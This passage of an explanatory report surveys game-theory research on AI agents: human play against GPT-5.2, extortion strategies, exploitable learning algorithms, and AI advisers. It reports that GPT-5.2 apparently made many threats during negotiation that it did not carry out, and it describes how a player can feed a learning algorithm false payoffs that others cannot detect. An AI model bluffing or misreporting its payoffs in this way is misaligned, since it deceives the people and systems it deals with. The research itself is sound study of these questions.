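| 55% | Optimiser | 37.4 | 45.2 | 82.6 |
| 85% | Person | 69.6 | 69.6 | 139.1 |
| 85% | Imitator | 66.3 | 63.4 | 129.7 |
| 85% | Optimiser | 87.4 | 56.1 | 143.5 |

The imitator earned 6 to 14 points less per round than the people it copied. Its human partners gained at most about 3 points, and in the longest games they lost 3. So when people treated the imitator worse, most of the points it lost did not go to them.

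In the two shorter games, the optimiser never opened with cooperation, and people soon stopped cooperating with it. It outscored them but earned about as much as the imitator, while its partners earned 23 to 27 points less than the imitator's partners.

In the longest games, the optimiser always opened with cooperation. The combined payoff was the highest in the experiment, but people received most of it. The payoffs imply that the optimiser cooperated in about 80 percent of rounds, compared with 54 percent for people. The optimiser earned 7 points less than the imitator and 13 less than a person.

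Its training probably explains part of this loss. The optimiser learned from a model of how people treat each other, but the people it later faced knew it was an algorithm and cooperated less. Developers who train an agent on games between people may therefore overestimate how much cooperation the agent will receive.

### A short conversation with GPT-5.2

Conversation can remove most of this disadvantage. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Participants knew whether they were playing GPT-5.2 or a person.

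| Partner | Chat | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 76% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in nearly every game, but cooperation broke down in 64 percent of them. The person defected first in 99.6 percent of those cases. This looks like exploitation, but the experiment can't show whether people would have treated a human partner better, because no participants played another person without chat.

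With chat before every round, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 at least as much as with a person. The 8-point difference in GPT-5.2's favour was borderline and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The difference may have arisen because GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation more reliably than people did.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation is enough because GPT-5.2 states a simple rule and mostly follows it. When it named a strategy, the strategy was nearly always to answer defection with defection.

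GPT-5.2 didn't always carry out its threats. In the games with chat before every round, players carried out only half of their threats when the partner defected. The paper's counts suggest that GPT-5.2 did most of this bluffing, although the paper attributes it to the participants. People made only about 14 threats in those games, so GPT-5.2 must have made roughly 94 or more of the 108 threats after which the partner defected.

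### Lower guesses against language models

People may also change their play because they expect a machine to reason better than a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three, first with other students and later with ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Their average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models, and the share who chose the equilibrium guess of 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent.

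Eleven students chose 0 against the models. Six of them expected the models to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that all three players would share the £3 prize.

Both models guessed 50. Any lower number beats two guesses of 50, so a student who guessed 23 or 29 would have won the full £3, as would one who guessed 0. The students therefore gained nothing by moving toward equilibrium, and the models lost because they guessed too high.

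Practice may explain part of the shift. In one of the four sessions, participants played the game against students first. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls to 4 points and could be due to chance. The models are also old, so students who expect low guesses from newer models may be more accurate.

### What reciprocity saves

In a one-shot game, a cooperative agent can't respond to exploitation. It can only decline to cooperate when too few people will return the favour, or let people know that its earnings go to a person. In a repeated game it can respond, and this changes what the other player gains by defecting. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs and an average game of five rounds, the expected results are:

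| Agent | Person | Agent's payoff | Person's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 185 | 185 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Always defects | 68 | 105 | 173 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 85 | 85 | 170 |

A person gains 35 points by always defecting against an agent that always cooperates, but loses 45 by doing so against one that plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also limits the agent's losses to someone who always defects. The agent earns 17 points less than it would by always defecting too, compared with 85 less if it always cooperates.

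If every person either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, an agent earns more by playing tit-for-tat than by always defecting, as long as more than 27 percent of people play tit-for-tat. Even in the games without chat, 58 percent of people's opening moves were cooperative, so an agent that opened with cooperation and then reciprocated would probably have earned more than one that always defected.

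As in the repeated games in the pricing section, a short punishment is enough to deter defection. Against tit-for-tat, a person who defects once and then cooperates again loses 17 points overall, and the agent loses about 24. If the agent never forgives and both players defect from then on, the agent loses 82. Without chat, GPT-5.2 often came close to this, and in about 60 percent of cases it kept punishing until the game ended.

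## What happens to total payoffs when anyone may deviate?

A deviation that benefits one agent may stop benefiting it once others copy it. Evolutionary game theory studies this with models in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, as happens when successful players have more offspring or imitators.

### Extortion among extortioners

An extortioner holds its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff P at χ times its partner's. If two extortioners with the same factor meet and earn A and B, then A − P = χ(B − P) and B − P = χ(A − P), so A − P = χ²(A − P). Because χ is greater than 1, both surpluses must be zero, and both players earn only P. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and a factor of 3, the row player's average payoffs per round in a long game are:

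| | Against an extortioner | Against someone who always cooperates | Against someone who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A lone extortioner among unconditional cooperators earns 3.73 while they earn about 3, so extortion spreads. As it does, extortioners meet each other more often. If their share of the population is e, they average 3.73 − 2.73e and the cooperators average 3 − 1.09e. These averages are equal when e is 4/9. Everyone then earns 2.52, less than the 3 that cooperators earned before there were any extortioners. This mixture wouldn't last, because a defector who joined it would earn 3.22.

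Extortion can also help a population escape from defection. Among defectors, an extortioner earns 1 like everyone else, so extortion can become common by chance. A cooperator who then joins earns 1.91 from the extortioners, more than the 1 they earn from each other. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) simulated this process with and without strategies close to extortion. Without those strategies, average payoffs were lower at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation.

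Generous strategies did best in large populations. They are vulnerable because unconditional cooperators earn just as much among them and can spread by chance. Selfish strategies then exploit those cooperators. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) finds a similar weakness in populations of learners that play generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. If learners with uniform learning rates become slightly more forgiving, they provably never return to the original strategy. They end up defecting almost all the time.

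### Where extortion survives

Extortion can last in very small populations, where a player's lead over its partner matters more. Suppose a newcomer joins N − 1 extortioners and earns a surplus of s from each of them. Each extortioner earns χs from the newcomer and nothing from the others, for an average of χs/(N − 1). This exceeds the newcomer's average of s only if χ is greater than N − 1. With χ = 3, the extortioners stay ahead only if the population has at most three members.

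Extortion can also last if the players come from two separate populations, because extortioners in the same population then never meet. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion benefits whichever population evolves more slowly. They suggest that this could affect host species and the microbes living inside them. The slower population resembles the fixed program in the experiments with people, since the other side does most of the adapting.

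When players interact only with their neighbours, extortion mainly helps others. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) found that extortioners act as a "Trojan horse" for cooperators, who then prevail even when the temptation to defect is very high.

### A tournament of 204 strategies

These models include only a few kinds of strategy. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204, including several extortioners. A strategy won a match if it outscored its opponent, but the final ranking depended on points per round:

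| Strategy | Rank | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| A generous strategy (ZD-GTFT-2) | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% | 69% |
| Always defects | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioner won 86 percent of its matches but came third from last, because it spent most rounds in mutual defection. Tit-for-tat never won a match but scored 0.83 points more per round than the extortioner.

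The best strategies, which computers had trained to score as many points as possible, behaved like extortioners toward weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. When Knight and colleagues started a simulated population with equal shares of the strategies and let the successful ones grow, only high-ranking strategies survived. These rankings depend on the entrants, though. Extortioners would have ranked higher in a tournament with more strategies that give in to extortion.

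### Selfish and fair learning rules

Evolution can also act on players' learning rules. McAvoy and colleagues let the two rules from their extortion simulations, one selfish and one fair, compete. Both learners try small random changes to their strategy. The selfish learner judges a change only by its own payoff. The fair learner keeps some changes only if they raise the total payoff, and others only if they narrow the gap between the players' payoffs. It applies the second test more often when the gap is wider.

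In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of runs and usually ended up defecting. When one of the two used the fair rule instead, most pairs cooperated. If both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner accepts changes that raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It loses points at first, but it can then learn to cooperate mainly in response to cooperation, which gives the selfish learner a reason to cooperate too.

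Whether the fair rule spreads depends on how long players learn before anyone compares results. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learners earn more with either kind of partner, so the selfish rule spreads even though two fair learners earn more than two selfish ones. With more than about 60 steps, fair learners earn more with either kind of partner, and the fair rule replaces the selfish one. In between, the outcome depends on which rule is more common at the start.

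Both parts of the fair rule are necessary. A learner that optimizes only for total payoff ends up cooperating with a partner who defects, and one that optimizes only for equality tends to reach equal but low payoffs.

The fair rule doesn't displace selfish learning in every game. In some snowdrift games, two selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff, although one may always get the larger share. The fair rule divides the same total more equally, so it has no advantage in average payoff.

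The simulations are good evidence that purely selfish learning can lose to a rule that isn't purely selfish. They don't show that the fair rule would survive against every other rule, because it was tested only against selfish learning. The fair rule also requires learners to know their partner's payoffs.

### One deviant among players who maximise the total

In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) consider players who can't see each other's payoffs. Their example is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it. An engineer wants to maximise the farm's total power, but each turbine's controller observes only its own settings and output.

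An existing algorithm can solve this problem if every player uses it. A player that is "content" repeats its usual action, apart from rare experiments. If its payoff changes, it settles on the new action and payoff u with probability

ε^(b(1 − u)),

where ε is a very small number, b is a constant and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise it becomes "discontent" and chooses actions at random until it settles. For two players, the chance that both settle on an outcome is

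ε^(b(1 − u₁)) · ε^(b(1 − u₂)) = ε^(b(2 − u₁ − u₂)).

As ε shrinks, the players spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total payoff, however that total is divided among them. The algorithm requires that any group of players can always affect the payoff of someone outside the group.

In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. With b = 1 and ε = 0.000001, two discontent players who land on mutual cooperation are about 16 times as likely to settle there as they would be if they landed on a given one-sided defection. But they still have only a one-in-a-million chance of settling each time they land on mutual cooperation, so reaching the best total could take a very long time.

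Now suppose one player, the deviant, uses a b twice as large as the other's. It becomes more reluctant to settle for a low payoff, and the algorithm in effect counts its payoff twice:

| Outcome | Deviant | Other player | Total | Total with the deviant counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Only the deviant defects | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Only the other player defects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
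| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Play moves to the outcome in which only the deviant defects. The deviant gains 0.3, the other player loses 0.5 and the total falls from 1.0 to 0.8. This happens only if the deviant's payoff has a weight above 5/3, because at lower weights 0.5 for each player still ranks above 0.8 for the deviant and 0 for the other. If both players double their b, the weights are equal again and they return to mutual cooperation.

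Defecting all the time wouldn't work either. The other player would then get 0 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it would learn to defect, and both would get 0.2. The deviant profits because it keeps changing its action until the other player settles on cooperation.

Since b can't exceed 1, a deviant can't use double the other player's b if that player already uses 1. Shah and Marden therefore describe another algorithm for the deviant, which leads play to the deviant's highest payoff whenever everyone else follows the original algorithm.

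They also prove that no other algorithm of this type fully solves the problem. If an algorithm leads to the highest total in every game that meets the requirement, then in some of those games a player gains by switching to a different one. The proof has one player keep the algorithm but feed it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player could record a payoff of 0.8 as 0.9, 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.2 as 0.01. The recorded total is then 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when only this player defects, so the algorithm leads this player to defect while the other cooperates. The other player can't detect the false numbers because it sees only its own actions and payoffs.

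Another theorem shows that no algorithm of this type always leads players to the best result available when some of the others are faulty, meaning that they always do the same thing or act at random. In one three-player game, a player gets stuck on one action, and player 1 can then earn only 0 or 0.1, whatever player 2 does. If player 1 took 0, player 2 could earn 0.9, but player 1 cannot learn this. Player 1 therefore takes 0.1 and player 2 also gets 0.1. The total falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and no player gains more than 0.1.

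Both theorems show that a failure occurs in at least one game, not that it occurs in most games. For example, if the outcome with the highest total payoff is also everyone's favourite, nobody has a reason to deviate. The theorems also cover only players who see nothing but their own actions and payoffs. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination could make such algorithms more robust.

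### Misreporting to one's own agent

False payoffs can also come from an agent's own user. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who each report their payoffs to a no-regret learning agent and let the agents play. A user may gain from a false report because it changes what the other agent learns to do, even though the user's own agent then does its best for the wrong payoffs.

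In one of their games, two firms choose how much to produce. The price in dollars is 1 minus the firms' total output in thousands of units, and each unit costs 50 cents to make. When reports are truthful, each agent learns to produce 167 units and each firm earns $27.78.

Suppose firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs only 37.5 cents. The agent raises output to 250 units, and firm 2's agent responds by cutting its own to 125. In this table, the firms' profits use their true costs, and the buyers' gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay:

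| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Both firms | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 cents (true) | $27.78 | $27.78 | $55.56 | $55.56 | $111.11 |
| 37.5 and 50 cents | $31.25 | $15.63 | $46.88 | $70.31 | $117.19 |
| 40 and 40 cents | $20.00 | $20.00 | $40.00 | $80.00 | $120.00 |

Firm 1 earns its Stackelberg value, because the false report commits its agent to a high output and the other agent adapts. If both users can misreport, in equilibrium each reports 40 cents. Both firms then earn less than if both told the truth, though buyers gain more than the firms lose. If only one firm went back to reporting honestly, it would earn only $17.78.

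Misreporting can instead help both users. In a game like the one where commitment raised the total, one user's payoff rises from 2 to nearly 3 when both misreport, and the other user gains too. In games resembling matching pennies, each user may gain by being the only one to misreport, but when both choose their best reports, they earn exactly what they would have earned if both had been honest.

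The rules of a market can change who has a reason to lie. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is normally best. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that users of learning agents still have a reason to misreport in this auction, but prefer to tell the truth in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid. These results assume that the agents learn for a long time and that users can predict how the other agents will respond.

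### AI advisers with many clients

An AI model that advises many people or programs can change many players' strategies at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models several such advisers, each of which tries to raise its own clients' payoffs. Clients meet at random and follow the advice they receive.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators lose 2 each and two defectors lose 4 each. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One adviser has 90 percent of the clients and the other has 10 percent. These are the average payoffs per client:

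| Advice | Large adviser's clients | Small adviser's clients | All clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advise defection | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Both advise cooperation | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the small adviser advises defection (equilibrium) | −2.3 | −0.4 | −2.11 |

The large adviser recommends cooperation because its clients mostly meet each other. The small adviser's clients mostly meet the large adviser's clients, so they gain by defecting. Compared with universal cooperation, the small adviser's clients each gain 1.6 and everyone else loses 0.3. The average payoff falls by only 0.11 because so few clients defect. Everyone still does better than independent players, who would all defect.

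Shared advice changes the equilibrium only if an adviser has clients on more than one side of the same game. Although a larger share of clients can be a disadvantage, the larger adviser's clients do better in a game that rewards players for matching the majority.

Repetition makes many more outcomes possible. Shaki and colleagues prove that advisers who care enough about the future can sustain almost any achievable set of payoffs, as long as each adviser gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. No adviser can then gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Universal cooperation is one such outcome, but so are many with lower totals, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

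Punishment is difficult because advisers see what players do but not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver, each of whom must blame one of the others. If each is blamed once, all go free with a payoff of 0. If two blame the same person, that person loses 2.1 and the accusers gain 1 each, for a total of −0.1. Each of three advisers has 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent of those in each of the other two.

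Suppose the advisers have agreed that burglars should blame the driver, but 1 percent of burglars blame the planner instead. Everyone can see that someone has deviated, but not who. One adviser has most of the burglars, but each of the others also advises enough to have caused the change.

The proof solves this by reviewing one adviser at a time. At secret, random moments, the adviser under review tells all its clients in a role to take the same action. If another adviser deviates at one of those moments, the combined change in behaviour is larger than the adviser under review could have caused alone. This clears the adviser under review, and the review moves on to the next one. If unexpected changes are too frequent but never that large, the other advisers punish the one under review for a fixed period.

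The method requires every adviser to know the others' client shares and to follow a complicated procedure. It also assumes that clients obey and don't switch advisers. Shaki and colleagues present the model as a possible future and don't claim that today's AI systems behave this way.

### When a profitable deviation raises the total

If players have already reached the highest possible total payoff, a deviation cannot raise it. Any player who gains by deviating must therefore leave the others worse off by at least as much in total. Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma is an example.

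If players start in a Nash equilibrium, by definition no player can gain by deviating unless the others change their play too. The effect on the total payoff depends on how they respond. When a fair learner leads a selfish one from defection to cooperation, both gain. But when one firm's agent produces more, the other firm's agent cuts back to limit its losses, and the firms' combined profit falls.

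The effect can change again when others copy the deviation:

| Deviation | Deviator's gain | Change for the other player | Total if one deviates | Total if both deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extorting an unconditional cooperator | +0.73 | −1.09 | 6 → 5.64 | 6 → 2 |
| Doubling the weight on one's own payoff | +0.30 | −0.50 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Underreporting costs, counting only the firms | +$3.47 | −$12.15 | $55.56 → $46.88 | $55.56 → $40.00 |

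Including buyers in the total reverses the last result, because they gain more than the firms lose. Price-fixing, by contrast, raises the sellers' combined profit by less than buyers lose.
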